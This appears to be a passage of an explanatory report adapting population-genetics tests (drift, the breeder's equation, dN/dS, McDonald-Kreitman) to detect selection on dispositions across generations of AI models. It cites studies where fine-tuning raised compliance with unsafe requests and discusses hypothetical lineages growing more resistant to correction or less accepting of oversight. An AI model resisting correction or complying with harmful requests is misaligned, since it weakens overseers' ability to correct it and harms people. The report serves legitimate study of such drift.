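The average difference between siblings and their parent is the directed variation, and the spread among siblings determines how fast lineages drift. Suppose acceptance starts at 80 per cent, each round of training lowers it by 1 point on average, and siblings differ with a standard deviation of 3 points. After five generations the control lineages will average 75 per cent, with a standard deviation between them of 3 × √5, or 6.7 points. A commercial family that fell from 80 to 66 per cent over five generations would be only 1.3 standard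 deviations below the average control lineage, although the fall would look alarming without that comparison.

The researcher also runs a second set of lineages that differ only in how the next parent is chosen, for example by always keeping the best coder. Directed variation affects both sets, so it largely cancels when the researcher subtracts one average from the other. With twenty lineages in each set, a 9-point gap between the averages would be more than four standard errors. That would be strong evidence of selection, although 9 points means little for a single family.

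The researcher first has to subtract measurement noise from the spread among siblings. If the siblings' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and repeated tests of a single sibling have a standard deviation of 4, the true standard deviation among siblings is √(25 − 16), or 3 points.

The calculation also assumes that each child starts exactly where its parent ended. If a child keeps only a share b of its parent's deviation from the average, the variance between lineages stops growing and settles at σ²/(1 − b²), where σ² is the variance among siblings. With b = 0.5, the standard deviation between the control lineages stays below 3.5 points. If their average were still 75, the family at 66 would be 2.6 standard deviations below it instead of 1.3. A researcher therefore needs to know b as well as the shift and the spread.

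### Differences between seeds

The spread is the easiest of these to measure, since it takes only one generation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats it as a "noise floor". The researchers had been comparing training recipes as if rerunning a recipe would give the same score. When they retrained with only the seed changed, the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance that error bars usually reflect.

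The same problem affects safety tests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small open models from Meta and Mistral on general instruction data with no safety questions, and repeated each run with five seeds. They then sent every model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, two seeds with the same data and settings gave rates of 0.73 and 0.82. Some of that gap is noise in the replies, which could contribute a standard deviation of up to about 0.02 with 440 requests. Fine-tuning raised the rate well above the original model's in every case, so the directed variation was larger than the differences between seeds.

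The best figures on opinions come from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers, and trained three open models on answers from both groups, mixed in chosen proportions. A model's agreement score is the share of its answers that match the first group's majority, out of those that match either group's. The training combined supervised fine-tuning (teaching by example), preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning (rewarding the model's own sampled answers).

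Liu and colleagues repeated each of their five training sequences with three seeds. The typical standard deviation between seeds was lowest, at 0.012, when OLMo-2-7B went directly from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation. It was highest, at 0.076, when the same model had a stage of reinforcement learning in between. The speed of drift therefore depends on the training sequence, and a developer who adds a stage may need a new baseline.

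The result also depends on how much of the training the researcher repeats. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small models and attributed 49 per cent of the variance in how often they complied with harmful requests to the pretraining data, 32 per cent to the pretraining run and 19 per cent to the seed of the later training.

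Researchers can also vary the training documents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) includes a check with five runs, each trained on a different random sample of documents from one pool. Because the samples share a pool, the spread between runs is a lower bound on the spread that fully independent data would give. The researchers kept the amount of text constant because they had found that changing it also changed the behaviour. The amount of text also needs to stay constant in a control lineage, or a difference in training length will look like a difference in seed.

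Most of these experiments use models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may vary less. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-word predictions differ between models trained with different seeds. The predictions became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply. In larger models they slowly converged again, and did so faster as model size increased, but in the smaller models they never did. Predictions of frequent words also converged more reliably than predictions of infrequent ones. Nobody has shown that dispositions follow the same pattern, but if they do, baselines from small models would overstate the rate of drift in a flagship model, and a test that relied on them would miss real selection.

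Data are scarce mainly because of cost. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measures cognitive biases in models fine-tuned with three seeds, and notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Three seeds give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If the variation is bell-shaped, the 95 per cent interval runs from about half the measured value to about six times it. With eight seeds it runs from about two thirds to twice the measured value, and with twenty from about three quarters to one and a half times. Pooling across many settings, as Liu and colleagues did with eleven mixtures, helps if the true spread is similar in each.

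### What a child keeps of its parent

Liu and colleagues also provide evidence on the share b. They gave eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings, with agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99, and then trained each version further on new mixtures of opinions. A second round of supervised fine-tuning reset the leaning almost completely, and every version became balanced when 40 to 60 per cent of the new answers were Democratic. Preference optimisation on a balanced mixture left the versions close to where they had started. So b was near 0 for supervised fine-tuning, which would mostly erase seed differences over generations, and near 1 for preference optimisation, which would let them accumulate.

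Distillation passed on much less. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on the answers that teachers with opposite leanings gave to ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics, and included no opinion questions. The teachers' agreement scores differed by 62.8 points on average, while their students' differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, or roughly 2 to 9 per cent as much. The transfer was small, but the training data gave no obvious reason to expect any.

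These results affect the choice of training data for a control lineage. Supervised fine-tuning on a balanced dataset would pull a strongly partisan parent back to the middle, which is directed variation. Training on the parent's own answers, in the proportions in which it gives them, is more neutral.

Fraser and colleagues ran one generation of this control. They had a Llama model answer the questions in their instruction datasets and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Afterward, it fulfilled a far smaller share of unsafe requests than it did after training on human-written answers to the same questions. On one dataset, that share fell below the original model's after the first pass through the data, then ended slightly above it. Most of the loss of safety therefore came from the content of the human-written answers, and little from the fine-tuning process itself.

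### Drift in a finite training sample

Repeating that step over many generations produces drift even if nobody filters the answers. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, the biologist Giorgio Gilestro calculates how fast this happens. Gilestro treats the model's knowledge as a list of items, each with a probability, where an item may be a fact, a capability or a way of behaving. In each generation, the child's probabilities are the item frequencies in n samples drawn from the parent. This is the Wright–Fisher process, with samples in place of organisms.

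Gilestro measures diversity as the probability H that two items drawn at random differ. When two draws from the child trace back to the same sample, which happens with probability 1/n, they must be the same item. Otherwise they are two separate draws from the parent, and differ with the parent's probability H. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/n, and after t generations

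E[H_t] = H₀(1 − 1/n)^t

where H₀ is the starting diversity. Gilestro's simulator matched this formula to within 0.5 per cent. With 200 samples, a lineage loses half a per cent of its diversity in each generation and takes about 138 generations to lose half. With 20 samples it loses 40 per cent in ten generations.

Drift reduces variation within lineages and, on average, increases variation between them by the same amount. Suppose a model resists correction in half of its answers, and each successor learns from 200 answers by the model before it. The expected share of resistant answers stays at one half, but after ten generations its variance between replicate lineages is 0.25 × (1 − 0.995¹⁰), which gives a standard deviation of about 0.11. Even without selection, some lineages will have become noticeably more resistant to correction and others noticeably less.

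Trained networks do not copy a sample exactly. Gilestro ran several through the same loop and found that they departed from the formula in opposite directions. Two small networks that generate sequences smoothed the distribution by giving some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts. A network that generates images sharpened the distribution by concentrating on its most common outputs. When it was trained repeatedly on its own drawings of handwritten digits, it went from thirty kinds of digit to one within fifteen generations. Adding one adjustable parameter to the copying step reproduced each departure, so Gilestro describes a real learner as "Wright-Fisher plus a signed, measurable bias".

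Either bias could make a test falsely detect selection, because sharpening looks like selection for common behaviour and smoothing looks like selection that protects rare behaviour. Researchers therefore need to run the actual training procedure without selection and measure its bias before they use the formula as a null hypothesis.

Fresh data can mislead analysts in a similar way. When Gilestro added m samples of real data to each generation, diversity settled at a level that depended almost entirely on m, as long as the real samples were a minority. One real sample per generation preserved about two thirds of the real data's diversity, and ten preserved about 95 per cent, however large the rest of the training set was. A developer who mixes the same few human-written examples about accepting correction into every generation may hold that disposition steady. The lineages would then differ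 less than drift predicts, and an analyst who did not know about the examples might infer selection for stability.

The decay formula describes samples from an idealised learner. Gilestro tested departures from it on small networks and artificial data, and did not measure dispositions. Gilestro, the sole author, reports that Anthropic's Claude models wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text under Gilestro's direction. The formula is a standard result in population genetics, so it does not depend on the experiments.

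### A loop with a judge

Animal breeders have a simple way to predict the effect of choosing parents. The selection differential S is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of all the candidates. The breeder's equation gives the response R, which is the change in the average from one generation to the next:

R = h²S

h² is the heritability, the share of the parents' advantage that reaches their offspring. If a farmer breeds only from hens that lay 20 more eggs a year than the flock average, and their daughters lay 5 more than that average, the heritability is 0.25.

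A July 2026 experiment on what its author calls value dynamics applies this reasoning to language models. Working alone for five weeks, the author fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to favour risky gambles or to write insecure code. Each model then went through repeated rounds of training on its own answers. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to each prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two candidates it preferred as training data for the next round. For the gambling models, the experiment measured the share of answers that picked the risky option. For the coding models, it scored their descriptions of their own coding habits from 0 to 1 for insecurity.

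Whether this is selection depends on the unit. The judge selects among answers, but nobody selects among models, because each model has exactly one successor. In a family tree of the models, the change would appear as directed variation because it enters through the training data. A developer who trains eight sibling models and keeps two could use the same arithmetic for selection among models.

The simplest rule in the experiment is that the model's next value equals the average value of the answers the judge kept, which amounts to a heritability of 1. Over 340 rounds, this rule had an average error of 0.081, against 0.128 for assuming no change. The rule may not hold for other kinds of training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama model on 60 per cent Democratic answers and another on 40 per cent, and the models ended with agreement scores of 0.72 and 0.26. Each dataset was 10 points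 from balance, but the models ended 22 and 24 points from it, so the response can be more than twice as large as the differential. This overshoot largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

The differential can also be predicted before the judge chooses, by multiplying spread by agreement. Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six candidates for a prompt, and agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. Across 367 rounds, this product accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in the actual differentials.

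Breeders have long used a version of this formula with a third factor, the selection intensity, which measures how strict the selection is. For roughly bell-shaped scores, keeping the best two of six gives an intensity of about 0.95, which is close enough to 1 to leave out here. Keeping only the best one of six would raise it to about 1.27, and keeping the best one of fifty would raise it to about 2.25, so the formula needs the third factor when a developer releases one model out of fifty.

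The author used the same measurements, taken only from the first round (spread, agreement and mix of candidates), to forecast each run's final value, with an average error of 0.118 on the scale from 0 to 1. Assuming no change gave an error of 0.431, but that is a weak baseline because the judges were pushing many of the runs a long way. Extending the first round's trend in a straight line would have been a stronger one. The author also simulated the runs with random noise added to each step. The simulated final values had a standard deviation of 0.387, compared with 0.370 for the real ones, and 89 per cent of the real final values fell inside bands meant to contain 80 per cent.

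In one set of runs that differed only by seed, the value rose in some and fell in others. The judge's agreement with the value depends on which candidates it sees, and training keeps changing the candidates, so small random differences early on led the same judge to push in opposite directions. The judge was selecting in every run, but chance determined the direction. An analyst who saw only the final models would find no common direction and a very wide spread, which looks like rapid drift. Cases like this led Cain and Currey to object to counting random fluctuations in selection as drift. An analyst can use the log of the judge's choices to tell this selection from drift, because the log shows a non-zero differential in each round.

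The experiment is small. It covers two model families and two traits, with short runs and one way of training on the kept answers. One of the traits is only the model's description of its own habits. In one intervention, the author added new variation to a run that had become stuck, and in another, replaced the judge with one that always preferred the safe option. Both had the predicted effect, but each was run only once.

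### One round of selection, worked through

Suppose the six candidate answers to each prompt have a spread of 0.2 and the judge's agreement with the value is 0.5. The expected shift is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per round.

If the agreement is zero, the kept answers differ from the pool only by chance. The average of two answers picked at random from six has a standard deviation of about 0.13 around the pool's average. Averaged over 50 independent prompts, the standard deviation falls to 0.13/√50, or about 0.02. A shift of 0.1 would then be five standard deviations from the result expected under random choice, which seems decisive after a single round.

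A single round is not decisive, because training adds noise. In the July experiment, models missed the average of the kept answers by 0.081 on average. If the errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.10, as large as the expected shift. Detecting a shift of 0.1 four times out of five after one round would take about sixteen lineages with the judge and sixteen with random choice. After four rounds, the expected shift would be 0.4 if spread and agreement held steady, while independent errors would accumulate to a standard deviation of about 0.2. Four lineages of each kind would then be enough. Both designs take 32 rounds of training in total, but the longer runs give the agreement more time to change.

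The 50 prompts also have to be independent. If they were paraphrases of five questions, and answers to paraphrases of the same question tended to vary together, the noise from random choice could be up to three times as large.

### Calibration on lineages with known causes

Researchers who control how models are chosen in each lineage know whether it was under selection, so they can check whether a test gives the right answer. A useful set would include several kinds of lineage.

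| How the researcher builds the lineages | Result a good test should give |
| --- | --- |
| A random-number generator picks each survivor | Drift only |
| Random survivors, with training data that favours agreeing with the user | Directed variation, no selection |
| Keep the sibling that scores highest on the disposition | Direct selection |
| Keep the best coder, in a family where coding and the disposition go together | Indirect selection |
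| Toss a coin each generation, then select for or against the disposition | Selection without a lasting direction |

The lineages without selection give the false-alarm rate. Suppose a test designed to raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time compares a family's total change with the spread that drift would produce, and ignores directed variation. In the control lineages described earlier, which lose 1 point per generation and have siblings that differ by 3, it would raise a false alarm in about 12 per cent of lineages after five generations and about 32 per cent after twenty, because the steady shift grows faster than the spread from drift. Subtracting the measured shift brings the rate back to 5 per cent.

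Detecting such a fault takes many lineages. With twenty controls, a sound test should raise one false alarm on average, and about a third of the time it will raise none. With a hundred, it should raise about five, and it would raise twelve or more less than once in a hundred attempts. A hundred lineages are easy to simulate, as Gilestro did to study the effect of fresh data, but expensive to train. It makes sense to calibrate the test first on simulations, then on small networks, and to use the few affordable lineages of larger models as a final check.

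The miss rate comes from the lineages run with selection. In Eicher's simulation, an unscored trait had a correlation of either 0 or 1 with the test score. A test for selection that flagged any run with a final value above about 0.21, two standard deviations above the average at a correlation of 0, would flag nearly all the runs at a correlation of 1. Real correlations are probably somewhere in between, where the miss rate would be higher, so the simulation needs to include weak correlations to be useful for calibration.

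Gilestro trained three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on one new skill per generation for six generations. One version of the experiment kept all three lineages throughout, while another replaced the worst-scoring lineage with a copy of the best after every generation. This selection raised average accuracy early on, but among lineages that never merged, final accuracy was 0.804 with selection and 0.796 without it. By the end, every lineage had trained on every skill, and the small set of added weights had limited capacity. A test that compared only the last generations would find almost no sign of selection, even though it had occurred in every generation.

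Two matched runs by Riis show why the choice of statistic matters. Riis fitted a simple model, which predicts each word from the previous two, to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and then trained it on its own output for ten generations. One version had no filter, and the other favoured words likely to lead to continuations the model could support. The unfiltered version lost rare word sequences and its text became more generic, while the filtered version's text became more repetitive. A test based only on loss of variety would flag both versions or neither, so it would need a second measurement to tell them apart, such as how long the model could write before running out of familiar contexts, which the filter improved.

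Calibration can go wrong if the analyst adjusts a test until it gives the right answers on the known lineages. The analyst should set the thresholds on half of the lineages, while a colleague who knows how each lineage was built holds back the rest. The analyst then runs the finished test on the held-back lineages without knowing how they were built, and the colleague counts the false alarms and misses.

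## Ratios of functional to neutral change

Training control lineages is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it for a closed commercial family. Biologists who compare species have a similar problem, since nobody can rerun the evolution of mice without selection. They usually find a control inside the genome instead. Some mutations change a protein and others leave it as it was, and both kinds arise from the same copying errors over the same period. If the mutations that change the protein have spread less often than the others, selection has probably removed some of them. To copy this method, AI researchers would need a reference class, a set of traits free of selection, in the same models as the dispositions they want to study.

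### Counting changes per site

A gene is a string of chemical letters (A, C, G and T) that cells read three at a time. Each group of three, called a codon, specifies one amino acid, and a chain of amino acids makes a protein. Several codons can specify the same amino acid. *Natural Selection III. Genome-wide extent of selection* (Pritchard, 2023) gives the example of CCC, which specifies proline. A mutation to GCC is non-synonymous because it replaces proline with alanine, while a mutation to CCG is synonymous because the codon still specifies proline.

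Random mutations are more often non-synonymous because the genetic code has more possible mutations of that kind. *Practical Approaches for Detecting Selection in Microbial Genomes* (2016) explains that biologists therefore have to adjust the raw counts by the ratio they would expect without selection. They divide each count by the number of sites where that kind of mutation could occur. In CCC, every change to the third letter is synonymous and every change to the first two is not, so the codon has one synonymous site and two non-synonymous ones. In AAA, which specifies lysine, only one of the three possible changes to the third letter is synonymous, so the codon has a third of a synonymous site.

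Suppose a gene has 700 non-synonymous sites and 200 synonymous ones, and two species differ by 14 non-synonymous changes and 20 synonymous ones. Then dN, the non-synonymous rate, is 14/700 = 0.02, and dS, the synonymous rate, is 20/200 = 0.10. The ratio dN/dS is 0.2, whereas the ratio of the raw counts is 14/20 = 0.7.

If synonymous mutations are neutral, a ratio near 1 means that selection has neither removed nor favoured changes in the protein. A ratio below 1 means that selection has removed many of them, and a ratio above 1 means that it has favoured them. Pritchard reports an average of about 0.14 for human genes. On the simplest reading, about 14 per cent of possible amino-acid changes are effectively neutral and selection removes the rest.

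The link to the strength of selection comes from the Wright–Fisher model. In a population of N individuals with one copy of the gene each, about Nμ new mutations arise at a site in each generation, where μ is the mutation rate. A neutral mutation takes over the population with probability 1/N. Neutral changes therefore become fixed at the rate Nμ × 1/N = μ, whatever the population size. If a mutation affects how many descendants its carriers leave, its chance of taking over changes, and dividing by the neutral rate cancels μ:

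dN/dS = S/(1 − e^(−S))

S is the selection coefficient scaled by population size. In a population of N individuals with one copy of each gene, S = 2Ns, where s is a variant's advantage in leaving descendants. The ratio is about 2.3 when S = 2 and about 0.31 when S = −2, and it approaches 1 as S approaches 0. In a family of 20 models, S = 2 means an advantage of 5 per cent. A new variant with that advantage would take over the whole family about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a neutral variant and under 2 per cent for one with a 5 per cent disadvantage.

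The formula assumes the same S for every new mutation at a site. Tamuri and dos Reis (2021), in *A Mutation–Selection Model of Protein Evolution under Persistent Positive Selection*, point out that this is odd, because reversing an advantageous change should be disadvantageous. When the fitness of each variant stays fixed, the long-run ratio cannot exceed 1. Ratios above 1 arise when selection keeps favoring new variants, as when influenza repeatedly alters a surface protein to escape its hosts' immunity. If a developer made a family of models more deferential once because customers liked it, then kept them that way for ten generations, the ratio would be low even though selection caused the change.

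### Variation within one population

The formula counts mutations that have taken over a whole population, but two bacteria from the same outbreak differ mostly in mutations that may still spread or disappear. Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2008), in *The Population Genetics of dN/dS*, found that the ratio does not have its usual meaning for such samples.

Under strong positive selection, a favoured mutation takes over so fast that two individuals picked at random usually both have it or both lack it. Neutral variants stay at intermediate frequencies for much longer, so the same two individuals often differ at neutral sites. The ratio can therefore fall below 1 while selection is promoting change. A few harmful mutations are always present because selection has not yet removed them, and they raise the ratio towards 1.

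Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin simulated both situations and estimated the ratio with standard software. The table gives their results at the higher of two mutation rates, with their selection coefficients converted to S.

| S | −10 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two separate populations | 0.002 | 0.11 | 1.07 | 3.2 |
| One population | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 1.5 |

Within one population, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio at S = 4 ran from 0.75 to 2.8, so it included values below 1. At the lower mutation rate, the software's best estimate was 0.5. The software failed in these cases even though the sequences were ten times as long as those in the comparison between populations.

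Among closely related strains, strong positive selection or moderate negative selection would produce a ratio near 1, just as drift would. Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin give the typhoid bacterium as an example. Two studies had found ratios near 1 among its strains and concluded that drift dominated its evolution, even though its population is large and antibiotic resistance is a strong advantage.

The sibling runs of one generation, or the variants that a company offers at the same time, are one population in this sense. A ratio calculated from their differences would be nearly useless as a measure of selection. Two families that separate companies have developed for several generations are more like two species, as long as the companies have not borrowed much from each other. Successive parents in a single lineage are also suitable if each generation descends from one model, since the differences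 between them are then fixed. (John McDonald and Martin Kreitman based a separate test on the contrast between variation within populations and differences between them.)

Some biologists still calculate the ratio within a population but draw more limited conclusions from it. *Multi-Parameter Genomic Evolution of SARS-CoV-2 Across Ten US States* (2026) cites the 2008 result and only compares the ratio's trajectory across periods and states.

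### Three candidates for a neutral class

The ratio works in genetics because synonymous and non-synonymous mutations come from the same process, so the mutation rate cancels. AI models have no genetic code by which to sort their changes, so researchers would have to choose a neutral class themselves.

| Candidate | Can researchers count changes? | Is there a denominator? | Is it really neutral? |
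| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight changes that leave the function the same | In principle, but fine-tuning hardly produces them | For reordering, yes; for rescaling, no | Yes, on the inputs considered |
| Component changes with no measured effect on performance | Yes, if someone logged them | The number of changes tried | Only relative to the benchmark |
| Behaviours nobody cares about | Yes, by testing | The length of the researcher's list | Only if people are truly indifferent |

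#### Weight changes that leave the function the same

A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a result. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's output, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) illustrates. A hidden layer of n units can be ordered in n! ways, so three units have six possible orders. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) multiplies these numbers across all the layers to get the minimum number of equivalent arrangements.

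Researchers can't use unit swaps as a clock, even though these swaps look like an ideal synonymous class. Training adjusts weights rather than swapping units, so each unit normally keeps its place during fine-tuning, and the number of swaps between parent and child is about zero. Two models trained from scratch have unrelated unit orderings from the start, so the number of swaps between them is as high after one generation as after ten.

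*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes another neutral change. In some networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it does not affect the output. The same is true for any positive factor, so there are infinitely many such changes and their number cannot serve as a denominator.

Which changes are neutral also depends on the architecture. Rescaling does not preserve the output with some common types of unit, and *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) discusses architectures in which swapping hidden units changes it. Neutrality can also depend on the inputs considered, since two models could agree on every English prompt but differ on Finnish ones. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) therefore defines two networks as equivalent on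 a given set of inputs.

#### Component changes with no measured effect

This candidate has a precedent in genetic programming, in which a computer breeds small programs and keeps those that solve a problem best. Hu (2010), in *Evolvability and Rate of Evolution in Evolutionary Computation*, bred 4,000 programs at a time towards a target formula. A change to a program counted as synonymous if the output stayed the same on 20 test inputs. Hu replaced the number of sites with the share of all attempted changes to a program, including rejected ones, that had altered its output. The ratio stayed below 1, as it does in most genes, but it rose when Hu raised the mutation rate. This is a serious flaw in a test for selection, because dividing by the neutral rate is meant to remove the effect of the mutation rate.

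AI developers could log every change they try to a model's design or training in the same way. They already publish part of this record as ablations, experiments that remove or alter one part of a model and measure the effect on performance. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, collected 935 ablations from 161 publications. Among the 568 major ablations, which removed a whole component, 68 per cent were harmful, 19 per cent neutral and 13 per cent beneficial. Smaller changes, such as altered settings, were neutral 32 per cent of the time. Neutral changes are therefore common enough to count, and the number of changes tried can serve as the denominator.

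Spiro's larger claim is that AI architectures evolve by the same statistical laws as organisms. This claim also relies on a count of architectural features that separate groups reinvented. The evidence that the distributions of effects match is weaker than it looks, because measurements of individual mutations were available for only two of the biological cases. For the others, Spiro generated artificial samples from published summary figures, so most of the comparisons of shape are between real ablations and reconstructed mutations. Spiro acknowledges this and bases the main conclusions on the percentages and fitted parameters.

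The percentages are uncertain too. A language model extracted 795 of the 935 entries. Spiro collected the other 140 by hand, and all of them were removals, none beneficial. Spiro attributes the difference to the automated entries' wider range, which includes substitutions that improve performance. But the 13 per cent refers to removals alone, so about 17 per cent of the automatically extracted removals must have been beneficial. Either the hand collection missed beneficial removals or the extraction misread some results. Published ablations are also a biased sample, because researchers often run them to show that a part of their design matters.

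Spiro's text gives no cut-off for how small an effect must be to count as neutral. In population genetics, a variant can be treated as neutral if its S lies between about −1 and 1, because selection then has little influence on it. In a family of 20 models, this range would include any change that alters a model's prospects of leaving descendants by less than about 2.5 per cent.

An ablation that leaves a benchmark score unchanged may still alter how a model responds to correction. This change is neutral under selection if developers choose models only by that benchmark, but it may not be if they also read transcripts or listen to testers.

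#### Behaviours nobody cares about

The most practical candidate for neutral change is change in trivial habits, such as which number a model picks between 1 and 10, which of two synonyms it prefers, or what it names the characters in its stories. Researchers can measure these with the same methods they use for dispositions. The denominator is the number of habits on the list, so whoever writes the list could double it by adding near-copies of existing habits. Researchers could limit this by drawing the habits from a fixed source before any testing, for example at random from a dictionary of synonyms.

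Treating a reference behaviour as neutral assumes that people don't select for or against it. Nobody scores a model's favourite number, but testers may well prefer a plainer vocabulary without noticing why. If selection holds the reference behaviours in place, they change less often than neutral behaviours would, and the ratio rises. The same problem arises in genetics. *Substitution-Mutation Rate Ratio (c/µ) As Molecular Adaptation Test Beyond Ka/Ks* (2025) recounts Spielman and Wilke's finding that when synonymous mutations are not neutral, the ratio can become arbitrarily high even if selection only ever removes changes.

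A habit also isn't necessarily neutral just because developers have released models with every version of it. Breen and colleagues treated all the amino acids found at a position in a protein as equally good, and calculated that the ratio should be far higher than it is. For one plant gene they expected 0.40 and observed 0.072. They concluded that interactions between positions must be widespread. McCandlish, Rajon and colleagues (2012), in *Epistasis not needed to explain low dN/dS*, replied that some acceptable amino acids are probably better than others. A simulation with unequal fitness and no interactions gave 0.024 for the same gene. Unequal fitness explained the low ratios of the nuclear and chloroplast genes in the dataset, but not all of the gap between expected and observed ratios for the mitochondrial genes.

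### An invented family with a ratio of 0.6

Suppose a researcher compares a model with an ancestor several generations back, testing 40 dispositions of interest and 60 reference behaviours. A trait counts as changed if the two models differ on it by more than the margin of error.

| | Changed | Unchanged | Share changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dispositions of interest | 12 | 28 | 0.30 |
| Reference behaviours | 30 | 30 | 0.50 |

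The ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. If training alters both kinds of trait equally often and selection does not act on the reference behaviours, about 20 dispositions should have changed. Only 12 did, which suggests constraint, perhaps because developers tended to drop models whose dispositions had shifted. In the formula, a ratio of 0.6 corresponds to an S of about −0.95, or a disadvantage of roughly 2.4 per cent in a family of 20.

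Researchers can check such a table with Fisher's exact test. *Comparing Evolutionary Rates Using An Exact Test for 2 × 2 Tables* (Thompson, Maher and colleagues, 2014) describes the test and extends it to fractional counts. If both kinds of trait changed at the same rate, the probability of a table at least this unlikely would be about 6 per cent. An approximate 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so a hundred traits are barely enough to detect a difference of this size.

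Counting a trait that changed twice as a single change also underestimates the number of changes, more so in the faster-changing class. If changes occurred at random and never restored an earlier state, correcting for repeats would lower the ratio to about 0.51.

The assumption that both kinds of trait change equally easily matters more. Suppose 20 per cent of the dispositions and 50 per cent of the reference behaviours change in control lineages of the same length. The ratio expected without selection is then 0.4. The observed ratio of 0.6 is one and a half times as high, so the same table would now suggest that selection had favoured change in the dispositions. Measuring these rates serves the same purpose as counting sites in genetics, but it requires the control lineages that the ratio was supposed to replace.

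Even a sound ratio of 0.6 is compatible with strong directional selection on a few dispositions. For example, it could be that 30 of the 40 dispositions are tightly constrained and only 3 of them changed, while developers favoured change in the other 10 and 9 of those changed. The ratio would be 0.2 in the first group and 1.8 in the second, but 0.6 overall. Pritchard works through a similar case for a gene in which a fifth of non-synonymous mutations are neutral, 1 per cent give an advantage of 0.1 per cent, and the rest never spread. In a population of 10,000, the ratio is 0.4, although half the changes that became fixed were adaptive.

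Biologists can find such pockets by predicting where they will be. In 1988 Austin Hughes and Masatoshi Nei studied human immune-system genes whose proteins display fragments of germs. They predicted that selection would favour change in the region that binds the fragments, but not elsewhere. In one of the genes, the ratio was about 3.8 in that region and 0.64 in neighbouring parts. An AI researcher could likewise predict, before seeing any results, that dispositions testers notice within a few minutes will change faster than the others.

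The ratio also ignores direction. It would be 0.6 whether all 12 changes made the models harder to correct or the changes went in different directions.

### Training moves many traits at once

All these calculations treat each change as independent. In the standard model of dN/dS, a mutation arises at one site and spreads or disappears regardless of mutations elsewhere. Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin call this assumption unrealistic in many practical settings, and Tamuri and dos Reis say the same of amino acids within a folded protein. It is much less realistic for AI models, because an ordinary training run adjusts a large share of the weights together. In Kaplan's preliminary run, training on a single dose of harmful medical advice shifted both self-interest and acceptance of oversight.

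The 12 changed dispositions might therefore come from only two or three training runs that each changed several. If traits in both classes changed in groups of four, the effective sample would be 10 dispositions and 15 reference behaviours, and the interval for the ratio would widen to between about 0.2 and 1.8.

Linked changes also limit selection. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so over time a population can keep a useful mutation and lose a harmful one that arose beside it. Developers who choose among whole models must accept or reject all of a training run's changes together, so constraint on one disposition can also prevent harmless changes in others.

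Researchers can allow for this by treating each lineage, instead of each trait, as one observation and comparing the ratios of selected lineages with those of control lineages. A single commercial family would then count as one observation, even if the researchers tested a thousand dispositions.

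## Comparing variation within a generation with change between generations

In the invented family of the previous section, a ratio of 0.6 could mean that selection held the dispositions in place or that it favoured change in them, depending on how easily training alters dispositions compared with trivial habits. Geneticists have a test that avoids most of this difficulty. If one kind of neutral change arises ten times as often as another, it should be about ten times as common among differences within a species and among differences between species. Selection makes these two ratios differ. For AI models, differences among sibling runs could stand in for variation within a species, and differences between releases for differences between species. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a family of models, so the tables and scores for AI models below are invented.

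### Alcohol and fruit flies

McDonald and Kreitman (1991) introduced the test in *Adaptive protein evolution at the Adh locus in Drosophila*, using the gene for alcohol dehydrogenase, an enzyme that breaks down alcohol. They sequenced the gene in several flies from each of three species and classified each difference by whether it changed the protein (non-synonymous) or not (synonymous). They also separated polymorphisms, which vary within a species, from fixed differences, which distinguish species but are uniform within each one.

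| | Fixed differences | Polymorphisms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-synonymous | 7 | 2 |
| Synonymous | 17 | 42 |

These are the counts in a Macmillan textbook table credited to the 1991 paper. McDonald's own handbook page, *Fisher's exact test of independence*, and Metzler's (2020) lecture notes, *Statistics for EES and MEME*, both have 43 synonymous polymorphisms instead of 42. The extra one barely changes the results.

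A neutral mutation drifts through the population until it either disappears or becomes fixed. Neutral polymorphisms are an earlier stage of the process that produces neutral fixed differences, so both columns should have the same ratio of non-synonymous to synonymous changes. *Practical Approaches for Detecting Selection in Microbial Genomes* notes that the test compares raw counts and doesn't require calculating dN/dS. The number of sites where each kind of mutation can occur affects both columns equally, so it cancels.

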